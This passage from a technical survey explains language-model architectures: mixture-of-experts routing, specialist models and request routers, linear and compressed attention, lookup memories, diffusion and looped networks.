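DeepSeekMoE divided the experts into smaller ones. A layer that uses 2 of 16 experts can combine them in 120 ways. If each expert is split into four, the layer can use 8 of 64 small experts with the same amount of computation, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. The router can then match the computation to each token much more finely.

DeepSeek also added shared experts, which process every token. Without them, each routed expert has to learn what almost all text requires, such as basic grammar, so the layer stores the same knowledge many times. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and uses six of the routed experts per token.

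Smaller experts aren't always better in practice, and the combinatorial argument for them leaves out hardware speed and uneven load. Arcee chose larger experts for Trinity Large, with 4 of 256 active per token, because they ran faster on its hardware. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* cites research in which somewhat larger experts trained more efficiently and more stably when the load was uneven.

Kimi K3 also makes its routed experts smaller by having them work on a compressed vector. A matrix shared by all the routed experts reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, the chosen experts process the shorter vector, and another matrix restores the full width. The two shared experts still work at full width. This design, called LatentMoE, comes from Nvidia. It halves each routed expert from 66 million parameters to 33 million, so a layer can hold twice as many in the same memory. At that size,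 the routed experts together hold about 2.7 trillion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

Compression puts each vector through a longer chain of matrix multiplications, and in a network of this size its values can grow out of control. Moonshot rescales the vector before restoring its width and uses an activation function that levels off at 100. Marin 535B-A23B uses compressed experts with the same twofold reduction and also rescales the compressed vector.

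The first layers need separate treatment, but developers disagree about what kind. Arcee made the first six layers of Trinity Large dense to keep early processing stable. Dial used experts from the first layer of Marin 535B-A23B onwards. DeepSeek-V4 also has experts in every layer, but its first three layers use hash routing, the fixed formula described earlier. Hash routing can't collapse during training, but it ignores context, so the word "bank" always goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. Very common tokens also always add load to the same experts.

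### Memory and traffic between chips

Every expert has to stay in memory, as the hardware requirements for Ergo and Maverick showed. Kimi K3 needs at least 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so the operator has to spread the experts over many processors. With 32 processors, each one holds 28 of the 896 experts in every layer. A token's vector has to travel to whichever processors hold its 16 chosen experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can begin.

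At one byte per number, sending the compressed vector to 16 experts in each of Kimi K3's 93 layers creates up to 5.3 megabytes of traffic for a single token, not counting the results. Without compression, it would create twice as much. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more processors with very fast connections between them.

*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of hardware and software settings. Communication took 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 95.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The slowest Kimi K3 arrangement took nearly sixteen times as long as the fastest, so the average is a poor guide to a well-built service. The simulated computing and communication times also add up to the total, whereas a system that does both at once could lose much less time. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 that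 does this. Still, the results show that arithmetic per token is an incomplete measure of what a sparse model costs to run.

### Instability in training

DeepSeek had trouble keeping V4 stable during training. The loss repeatedly jumped, and returning to a saved copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found that routing seemed to make those values worse.

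DeepSeek's main remedy was to choose experts using slightly older parameters. The software fetches a batch some steps early, works out which experts each token will use, and stores the choices. When training reaches that batch, the network processes it with its current parameters but follows the stored choices. A sudden change in the network therefore can't alter the routing at once, which would explain why the extreme values stop reinforcing themselves. The procedure adds about 20% to training time while it is active. DeepSeek turned it on only after a jump in the loss and switched it off later, so the overall increase was negligible. It also capped the values inside the experts throughout training. DeepSeek concedes that it doesn't fully understand why the two techniques work.

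According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, early runs of Arcee's Trinity Large suffered from collapse, in which some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. The full run cost about 20 million dollars, roughly half the venture capital Arcee had raised, so the company could hardly afford to repeat it.

Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the bias method's fixed steps keep the biases from settling, because an expert close to its proper load gets as large a correction as one with no tokens. The resulting disturbance grows with the number of experts. They made the step depend on the size of the error, so an expert with no tokens now gets a correction of about 0.0005, while one that is 10% short gets about 0.0001. They also averaged the corrections over time to smooth out noise. An earlier version with no upper limit on the correction balanced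 the load quickly but became unstable later in training.

The final run processed 17 trillion tokens without a jump in the loss. This doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because Arcee was in a hurry and introduced five other stabilising measures at the same time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is evidence against a simple version of the diagnosis, since DeepSeek trained that model with the older bias method and 50% more experts than Arcee used. Fixed steps may be harmful only when combined with something else in Arcee's design.

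Meta chose a dense network for Llama 3.1 405B partly because it expected a mixture of experts to be less stable to train. Later experience suggests the risk is real but manageable. Dial reports that Marin's two earlier sparse models finished training with no jumps in the loss and ended within 1% of the loss he had predicted. But both were much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and developers rarely publish accounts of large runs they had to abandon.

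## The case for separate specialist models

Dense networks and mixtures of experts both keep every ability in one set of weights, which the operator has to load, update and test as a whole. Supporters of specialist models prefer to divide the work among separate networks. They argue that most requests are narrow and that a small model trained for one job can do it at a fraction of the cost. Separate models can also belong to different owners, and a company can update, audit or withdraw one while the others keep running.

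### The argument for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues, makes this argument about agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. An agent might have the model find a date in an email and then write a database query. The agent's instructions already confine the model to a small part of its abilities, so Belcak and colleagues see little reason to pay for the rest. They count a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

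Belcak and his co-authors work at Nvidia, which developed some of the small models they cite and sells processors that run models of every size. They present the views as their own and have invited critiques, which they promised to publish.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" cites Salesforce's xLAM-2 as evidence that small models are capable enough for agents. xLAM-2 has 8 billion parameters and outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. The paper also argues that the software around an agent usually expects output in one exact format. A developer can fine-tune a small model to produce only that format, whereas a general model that knows many formats will occasionally use the wrong one.

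Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. That is close to the ratio of the sizes, so it is plausible for dense models. The saving is smaller compared with a sparse model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so a dense 7-billion-parameter model would save a little under half of the arithmetic. It would still need only a fortieth of the memory, which makes the case for small models stronger on a laptop than in a data centre.

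The most common objection is that a larger model of the same generation will always do better, even on a narrow task, because it understands language better in general. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can fine-tune a small model for the task and let it reason for longer, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps. A developer could fine-tune the large model too, so this reply works best for tasks where extra quality has no value, such as extracting dates from emails once a model already does it reliably. A better model may still help a lot with a task such as finding a subtle bug.

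Another objection is that a specialist model's processors may sit idle. A provider of one general model can keep its processors busy with requests of every kind, but demand for a specialist may come and go. If a specialist costs a twentieth as much per request when its processors are always busy, but they are busy only 5% of the time, the saving disappears. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that the answer depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software to help.

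Belcak and colleagues estimated how many model calls specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents. They put the share at 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for the workflow tool Open Operator and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These are judgements based on what each agent does, as they did not replace the models and measure the results.

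### How developers make a specialist

A developer can pretrain a specialist from scratch on text from one domain. This gives the developer full control over the training data, but finding enough text is difficult. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion tokens. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) assembled a large collection of research papers, code and web text, but the medical papers in it came to only about 10 billion words.

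Continued pretraining avoids much of this problem by starting from a finished general model and training it further on domain text. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on another 201 billion tokens of mathematical text, about a tenth of the data used for its original training. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 14.7% to 39.5%, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 37.1%. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. It matters less for a specialist than for a general model, but a specialist that has forgotten too much may misread requests that mention anything outside its field.

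Fine-tuning uses far less data, usually examples of requests with good answers. Belcak and colleagues suggest collecting these from an agent that already runs on a large model. The developer records the agent's calls, removes private information, groups similar calls and fine-tunes a small model for each group. Belcak and colleagues consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough. One pass over 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about a two-thousandth of the compute used for the mathematics specialist. Specialists trained this way still depend on a general model for their first training data and may copy its mistakes.

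Reinforcement learning can train a model without a reference answer for every example. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works better for mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, than for legal advice, where scoring takes expertise.

### Request routers and the GPT-5 system

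A company that offers several models can use a request router to choose one for each request. The request router picks a complete model, unlike the router inside a mixture of experts, so an unsuitable choice affects the whole answer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it divided work between models by difficulty rather than by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower model that reasoned for longer on harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and measured correctness. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models took over.

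Even at release, OpenAI planned to combine these abilities in a single model. On 11 December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheap Go plans to the reasoning model, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note). An unsigned news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), gives a possible reason. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred quick answers. According to the same summary, the more expensive plans kept the router.

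Later releases moved partly towards the single model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 as a model whose reasoning effort the user can adjust. But OpenAI also kept a separately named fast model, and in May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all users (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). Product names don't show whether two versions share weights. The rollback is evidence about what users will wait for, but it is little evidence about whether the router chose well.

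A router can save money without choosing models well. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares the cost of running different models on ten sets of tasks. The total was 125.60 for GPT-5, 5.00 for DeepSeek-V3 and 52.17 for a router that chose among models at random, which is less than half the cost of GPT-5. A useful router has to give better answers than random choice does for the same money.

The choice of router can greatly affect how well a system of specialist models performs. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read each request and send it to one of several specialists. The system scored 41.5% on mathematics with one model as the router and 21.5% with another, although the mathematics specialist was the same and scored 50.4% when it received every problem. Averaged over all subjects, both systems did worse than the mathematics specialist alone.

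### Cascades and delegation

A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the request to an expensive one only if the cheap model's answer fails a check, so it doesn't need to judge the request in advance. If the cheap model costs c per request, the expensive one costs C, and the cheap one handles a share p of requests successfully, the mean cost is c + (1 − p)C. With costs of 1 and 20 and a share of 80%, the mean cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, a quarter of the cost of always using the expensive model. A perfect request router would reduce this to 4.8 by avoiding failed first attempts. At these prices, the cascade saves money as long as the cheap model handles more than 5% of requests, but the hardest requests take longer because they wait for both models.

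This calculation assumes that the check is free and always right. Suppose the cheap model answers 80 out of 100 requests correctly, and the check is wrong about a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. The check then passes 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones to users, and the other 26 requests go to the expensive model, which raises the mean cost to 6.2. Cascades are therefore most attractive where checking is cheap and reliable, such as running code against tests.

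Agents can also delegate work to small models, and Belcak and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. In one, a large model plans the work and calls small models as tools. In the other, ordinary software controls the sequence, and every model it calls can be a small specialist. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models by default and reserves large ones for tasks such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and drawing together long documents.

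When work is delegated, small differences in reliability compound across calls. If a task takes ten calls and any uncorrected error ruins it, a model that gets 99% of calls right completes about 90% of tasks, while one that gets 95% right completes about 60%. A developer comparing prices has to include the cost of catching and repeating failed steps.

### Training models apart and joining them

Routers, cascades and agents combine finished models without changing them. Several research groups have instead designed training so that separately trained parts will work together. Like DeepSeek, these groups often call a complete model for one domain an "expert".

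In Branch-Train-Merge, Li and colleagues first train one seed model on mixed text. They then copy it and train each copy on a different domain, such as legal opinions or computer code, with no communication between the copies. "Merging" here means adding the finished specialist to the set. To predict a token, the system averages the specialists' predictions, giving more weight to those that predicted the text so far more accurately:

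p(next token) = Σ p(next token according to specialist j) × p(domain j, given the text so far)

Suppose a legal model and a coding model start with equal weights, and the legal model assigns the preceding text four times the probability the coding model does. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the legal model then assigns the next token a probability of 0.5 and the coding model assigns it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

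Li and colleagues trained sets of eight specialists and compared them with ordinary transformers given the same number of training steps. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. With 1.3 billion parameters per specialist, the set averaged 14.6 across 16 domains, half of which were not in the training data, while the ordinary transformer averaged 16.3. Eight models trained on random portions of the text reached only 18.9, so extra parameters weren't enough without dividing the text by domain. A set of 64 specialists matched a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that had used 2.5 times the computing time.

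The eight specialists have 10.4 billion parameters in total, and the simplest way to use them is to run all eight on every token. Averaging their parameters into one network avoids this extra computation and loses only part of the benefit. On the eight training domains, perplexity was 13.0 for the full set, 13.4 for the averaged network and 14.2 for the ordinary transformer.

The owner of a set of specialist models can also delete one of them. In a set of smaller models, removing the specialist for a domain raised perplexity on that domain from 17.2 to 26.6 on average. But the seed model for this set had been trained on text from all eight domains, so the remaining models kept some of the deleted specialist's knowledge. Deletion is complete only if the seed model was not trained on that domain. When Li and colleagues trained the seed on JavaScript code alone, they got a stronger guarantee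 of deletion, but the perplexity of the full set rose to 19.2.

Branch-Train-MiX combines the specialists into a single mixture of experts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 2 7B separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the feed-forward parts of the three specialists and the original model as experts, and averaged all the other parameters. They then trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens so that a router could learn to choose between the experts. The table gives average scores on two tests per subject. The specialists' averages are calculated from their individual results.

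| Model | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics specialist | 29.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| Code specialist | 8.0 | 36.0 | 20.7 |
| Wikipedia specialist | 7.4 | 13.1 | 39.5 |
| Dense network trained on all the data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 |

The joined model nearly matched each specialist in its own subject and avoided most of the specialists' forgetting. It averaged 47.9 over a wider set of tests, compared with 44.5 for the dense network and 43.4 for the same kind of specialists combined by Branch-Train-Merge. But it used 11.1 billion parameters per token, while the dense network used about 7 billion. A closer comparison is the mixture of experts that Sukhbaatar and colleagues made by copying Llama 2's feed-forward parts and training them together from the start. It averaged 47.3 with slightly more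 compute. Training the specialists separately therefore improved quality only slightly, but it let the team process more than twice as many tokens for similar compute.

Joining the models also weakened the link between experts and subjects. The router sent many school mathematics problems to the code expert and the general one. Because the final training used all the data together, deleting the code expert would not remove everything the model had learned from code.

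### Modules that data owners can withdraw

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps the specialist modules separate. Shi and colleagues designed it for organisations such as hospitals and publishers, which may have useful text that they can't share or may later want removed. Everyone starts from the same public 7-billion-parameter model. A data owner adds a second copy of the model's feed-forward parts and trains only that copy, along with a small vector that the router uses to select it. The public feed-forward parts and the attention layers stay fixed, so the new module learns to work with them. Modules trained separately can then be combined in one network, and anyone running it can remove a module by deleting its parameters and its router vector.

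Shi and colleagues tested this with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. The combined network averaged 52.4 on a range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. They report a 41% relative improvement over the public model, but the improvement calculated from these averages is 24%. The network uses 20 billion parameters per token instead of 7 billion, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

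When data can be shared, keeping it separate sacrifices some performance. In a smaller test with four modules, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data with twice the compute averaged 51.5. With equal compute, and therefore half the data, joint training averaged 46.3.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the network got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Removing a module is guaranteed to remove the influence of the data used to train it, but not of any copies of the same articles left in the public data, which the team had filtered with an imperfect automatic classifier. An owner also can't recall copies of a published module that other people have already downloaded.

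A module can reveal some of its training text too. Shi and colleagues gave each model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and made ten attempts per document to get it to continue the text almost word for word. They succeeded for 1.6% of documents with the mathematics specialist and 0.7% with FlexOlmo, against 0.1% with a public model not trained on the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one document can influence the model.

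### Modules that form during training

Dividing text into subjects by hand is awkward, since a paper on medical statistics could belong to several. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), a project by Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, lets the divisions form during training. It uses a mixture of experts in which all the tokens of a document share a pool of experts. The router averages each expert's scores over the document, keeps the experts with the highest averages, and then selects each token's experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects tend to get similar pools, although nobody labels the subjects.

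Ordinary load balancing works against limiting each document to a small pool of experts, so Wang and colleagues balanced the load over many documents at once, which lets the collection as a whole use every expert. They also varied the pool size at random, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with any other.

One mixture-of-experts model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion per token and has 128 experts per layer, of which eight process each token. After training it on a trillion tokens, its developers kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. Performance fell by about one percentage point with 32 experts left and about three with 16, compared with about 10 and 15 points for an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data. A single worked example was enough to identify a suitable subset, so a user with limited memory could load a small part of the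 model for one kind of work.

Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the full model as matching the ordinary one. It scored lower on four of the five groups of tests, including 12.0% against 13.9% on GSM8K, and higher only on MMLU. Both models are also far smaller than current frontier models, and their mathematics scores are so low that a reduced model could not score much lower.

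EMO's experts divided by subject. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups corresponded to topics such as health or American politics, whereas in the ordinary model they corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions and proper names. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-expert subset of EMO separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the subset on its own.

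## The case for changing attention or the way text is generated

Most sparse networks and specialist models still use some form of attention throughout and generate text one token at a time. Critics object that the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length and that its cache grows with every token. They also object that every token goes through the same number of layers, however hard it is to predict.

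The number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of the text's length because attention compares every token with all the tokens before it. Each layer makes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that software such as FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of comparisons but still has to compute them all. This computation hardly matters for a short question, but it matters a great deal for an agent that reads a large code base. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes it as an obstacle to longer written reasoning, since a model has to attend to its own reasoning too.

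The cache's memory use can be just as much of a problem. A common configuration stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each for every token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, that is 4,096 bytes per token per layer, so a network with 60 such layers would need about 246 gigabytes for a single text of a million tokens.

The objection about depth is that the model uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the step. In Kimi K3, a token passes through 93 layers whether the model is finishing a familiar phrase or taking the decisive step in a proof. The model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes requires another pass through the layers, but it then has to put every intermediate step into words.

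### Linear attention and hybrid networks

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. An attention layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own matrix, S. Multiplying S by a key gives roughly the value stored under that key, as in a lookup table. After each token, the layer updates S and discards the token's key and value. The work per token therefore stays constant, and the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

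Moonshot AI's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), updates the matrix like this:

S_t = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) S_{t−1} + β k vᵀ

Here k and v are the new token's key and value, with k scaled to length one. The network also computes β, a number between 0 and 1, and α, a list of such numbers with one for each row of the matrix. The update has three parts:

- Diag(α) multiplies each row by its own number, so the layer forgets some old information faster than the rest.
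- (I − β k kᵀ) finds the value that the faded matrix holds under the key k and removes a share β of it. This is the correction.
- β k vᵀ writes the same share of the new value under that key.

Suppose the matrix has two rows and one column, holding 6 and 4. With α = (0.5, 1), the first row fades to 3 and the second stays at 4. The new token's key points entirely at the first row, its value is 10 and β is 0.5. The layer removes half of the 3 and adds half of the 10, so the first row becomes 6.5 and the second remains 4. With β = 1, the layer would have replaced the 3 with 10.

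Early forms of linear attention added each new value to the matrix without correcting what was already stored. If a text first put a meeting on Monday and later moved it to Thursday, a lookup could return a blend of the two. State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size state. They fade its old contents and add new information without first looking up what that information should replace.

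Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next, includes the correction but fades the whole matrix at one rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose developers switched from Gated DeltaNet to KDA because separate rates allow more selective forgetting. The correction is still less flexible than the forgetting because a single β sets the correction's strength for the whole head, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

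The matrix in Kimi K3 is 128 by 128, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so it holds 16,384 numbers. An ordinary head with keys and values of 128 numbers each stores more than that after 64 tokens. A matrix with 128 rows can keep at most 128 keys completely separate. Beyond that, keys overlap, and a lookup returns traces of other values along with the right one. The blogger jianyuh (2025) notes that linear attention has historically been worse than full attention at recalling and copying earlier text. A typical example of text that is hard to recall is a serial number on the first page of a contract, because the layer sets how much of it to keep before processing any question about it.

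Hybrid networks therefore keep full attention in some layers, where the original entry remains available to any token. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of gated multi-head latent attention, slightly less than three to one. Multi-head latent attention stores one short vector per token, from which all the heads recover their keys and values. With three linear layers for each attention layer, only a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the text. But those layers still compare every pair of tokens, so the hybrid reduces the quadratic computation without removing it.

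Moonshot changed the attention in those layers in the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it keeps the 69 KDA layers but uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reads only selected entries, in the other 24.

A fixed-size state also makes it harder to reuse earlier computation. When two requests begin with the same long document, an operator can reuse the ordinary cache up to the point where the requests diverge. A KDA matrix mixes everything read so far, so the operator can resume only from points where the software saved a copy. Moonshot acknowledged this difficulty in its announcement of *Kimi K3* and wrote new caching software to address it.

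A state that changes with every token may also help with the objection about depth. For example, a text might repeatedly move a date forwards or backwards by a few days and end with a question about the day of the week. Ordinary attention has to work out the total within a fixed number of layers, while a running state takes one step per token. A layer could represent the day as an arrow and turn it by a seventh of a circle for each day, but standard KDA can only shrink or replace what its matrix holds, not rotate it.

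*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that letting the entries of α go down to −1 and β go up to 2 is enough to fix this. With β = 2 the correction becomes a reflection, a negative entry in α supplies another, and two reflections make a rotation. In the paper's tests, the change helped with artificial tracking tasks but left ordinary language modelling about as good as before. Most text may need little tracking of this kind, or the ordinary model may already have other ways to do it.

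### Compressed sparse attention

DeepSeek-V4 keeps attention but reduces how much it has to process. Its layers mostly alternate between two kinds. One kind, compressed sparse attention, produces one merged entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of those four tokens and the previous four, with weights that the network computes from the text.

The layer then selects which merged entries to read. Each entry has a short extra key, and a small component called the indexer scores the entry by comparing this key with short queries from the current token. The token reads the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in V4-Pro and the top 512 in V4-Flash.

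The other kind, heavily compressed attention, merges 128 tokens into each entry and lets the current token read them all. Both kinds also let the token read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. A token can't read a merged entry until its group is complete, so without this window it would miss its nearest neighbours. For a text of a million tokens, the arithmetic for one layer is:

| Type of layer | Stored for the distant text | Read by one new token |
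|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1,000,000 entries | All of them |
| Compressed sparse attention (V4-Pro) | 250,000 merged entries | 1,024, plus the latest 128 tokens |
| Heavily compressed attention | About 7,800 merged entries | All of them, plus the latest 128 tokens |
| KDA (Kimi K3) | One 128 × 128 matrix per head | The whole matrix |

Compressed sparse attention can miss relevant information if the indexer gives its entry a low score. But the entry stays in the cache, and a later token can still select it, whereas information that has faded from a KDA matrix is gone from that layer. Merging four tokens into one entry also loses detail, but this is mild compared with compressing a million tokens into one matrix.

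The indexer itself takes compute. It scores all 250,000 entries for every new token, so the total number of scores still grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek reduces the compute per score by using short vectors and four-bit arithmetic. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the first indexer in the upper half of the network also scans the entire text and picks up to 16,384 candidate positions, so that the later indexers search only those.

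### How V4.1-Flash skips layers for the prompt

An agent usually reads far more than it writes, because every file it opens and every search result becomes part of its prompt. The network processes the prompt mainly to compute keys and values for use by the tokens it generates later. In an ordinary transformer, the keys and values in layer 30 depend on the output of layer 29, so every prompt token must pass through almost all the layers.

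V4.1-Flash removes this dependence for distant text. The upper 20 of its 40 layers get their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. This saves nearly half of the computation needed to process a prompt. The drawback is that the upper layers can use only layer 20's representation of distant text, which lacks the further processing that an ordinary transformer would provide.

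Each upper layer still needs its own keys and values for the short window of recent tokens. To reconstruct these exactly, the network would have to run the last 2,560 prompt tokens through the upper half, because each of the 20 layers looks back another 128 tokens. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and accepts an approximation, which it says barely affects the answers.

Layers also share their caches. The lower half of the network has three groups of six layers, and each group shares one cache with an entry for every two tokens. The upper half shares a single cache with an entry for every token, so the whole network stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 four-bit numbers and takes 288 bytes with scaling factors. Its indexer key takes another 68 bytes, for a total of 356. At 2.5 entries per token, the cache takes 890 bytes per token, which is the size DeepSeek reports.

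### Engram, a memory for short phrases

A transformer also uses some of its fixed number of layers for very simple work. Names and stock phrases often span several tokens, and the early layers have to piece them together every time. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares this to rebuilding a lookup table by calculation. It proposes Engram, which provides an actual table and so leaves more of the layers' computation for reasoning.

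At each position, Engram standardises the last few tokens, for instance by removing differences in capitalisation. Several fixed formulas each turn the resulting phrase into an address in the table, and the software fetches the vectors stored at those addresses. Training sets these vectors, like any other parameters. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own address, so different phrases sometimes share one. Using several formulas makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their addresses.

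A fetched vector may also be wrong for the context. Engram fetches the same vector for "White House" and "white house" after standardisation, although the first may refer to the American president's residence and the second to a cottage. Engram therefore compares the fetched vector with the token's current vector, which already contains information from the rest of the text. The comparison produces a number between 0 and 1, and Engram multiplies the fetched information by this number before adding the result to the token's vector. If the two vectors don't match, the number is close to zero and the lookup has little effect.

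V4.1-Flash has two Engram modules, each of which looks up the last two, three and four tokens. For each length, a module uses eight formulas, and each formula fetches a vector of 256 numbers from its own table of about 16 million entries. Each module therefore fetches 24 vectors per token. Together the two modules hold 196 billion parameters but use only about 12,000 of them per token.

Like a mixture of experts, Engram uses a small part of a large store, but its memory is easier to keep away from the processor. A router chooses experts using the token's current vector, which isn't available until the layer begins. Engram's addresses depend only on the tokens themselves, so the software can fetch the vectors from the server's ordinary memory while the processor works on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues report that this slowed the model by less than 3% with a table of 100 billion parameters.

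But a table can't replace the experts, because it always returns the same vector for the same phrase. In small models with a fixed number of parameters, Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they gave about a fifth to a quarter of the inactive parameters to Engram and the rest to experts.

### Diffusion language models

A left-to-right model makes one pass through its layers for every token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, one after another. In a diffusion language model, the number of passes doesn't have to match the number of tokens.

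*LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, masked diffusion. The software picks a random number t between 0 and 1, then hides each token of a text with probability t. The network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the remaining ones on both sides of each gap. Because t varies, the task ranges from filling in one missing word to writing almost the whole text. The training loss divides the errors by t, so a text with a tenth of its tokens hidden counts about as much as one with nearly all hidden.

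To generate an answer, the model starts with every position masked. On each pass, it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked for the next pass. If it keeps eight tokens per pass, 1,000 tokens take 125 passes. Each pass does more arithmetic than a left-to-right step because it processes many positions at once. But with fewer passes, the server reads the parameters from memory fewer times, which saves the most time when few users share each read.

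The model predicts the tokens within a pass separately, so they may not fit together. Suppose two masks could stand for either "New York" or "Los Angeles". "New" and "Angeles" may each be likely in their own positions, so filling in both at once could produce "New Angeles". If the model fills in "New" first, the next pass can take it into account. Keeping only the most confident predictions in each pass reduces such errors, but it takes more passes and makes generation slower.

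Looking in both directions also makes caching harder, since filling in a word can change the keys and values of all the others. Many diffusion models limit the problem by filling in one block of text over several passes, storing its keys and values, and then moving on to the next. Another drawback is that during training the model learns only by predicting hidden tokens, which on average make up half of each text it processes. Zhu and colleagues think this may be why their models did best with somewhat more of the compute spent on data.

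### Looped networks and reasoning in vectors

A looped network runs some of its layers repeatedly, which gives it more depth without adding parameters. This is the reverse of a mixture of experts, which adds parameters but little computation. A looped network could suit a device that has little memory, if slower output is acceptable.

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built a looped network with 3.5 billion parameters. The first two layers convert the text into an internal form, the next four run in a loop, and the last two produce the prediction. In each round, the loop receives its own previous output and the original input, which keeps its output tied to that input. With 32 rounds, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the network stores only eight.

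Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds at random during training so that the network would work at many depths. The trained model can stop looping once another round hardly changes its prediction, so it may use a few rounds for an easy token and many more for a hard one. Each extra round adds computation, and a server that handles many tokens together may have to wait for the slowest.

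Coconut, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds computation between written tokens. Normally a model uses its final vector to choose a token, which then becomes the next input. In Coconut's reasoning mode, the model skips this choice and uses the vector itself as the next input. It can do this several times before it returns to writing text.

A vector can carry much more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 passes on at most 17 bits, whereas a vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one.

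Coconut's training starts with written solutions and then replaces the written steps with vectors, a few at a time, so the method still depends on worked examples in words. Training is also slow because the model must compute each vector before the next, while an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a written solution at once. In both looped networks and Coconut, some of the reasoning no longer appears as text that a person can read.

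### LeCun's objection to predicting text

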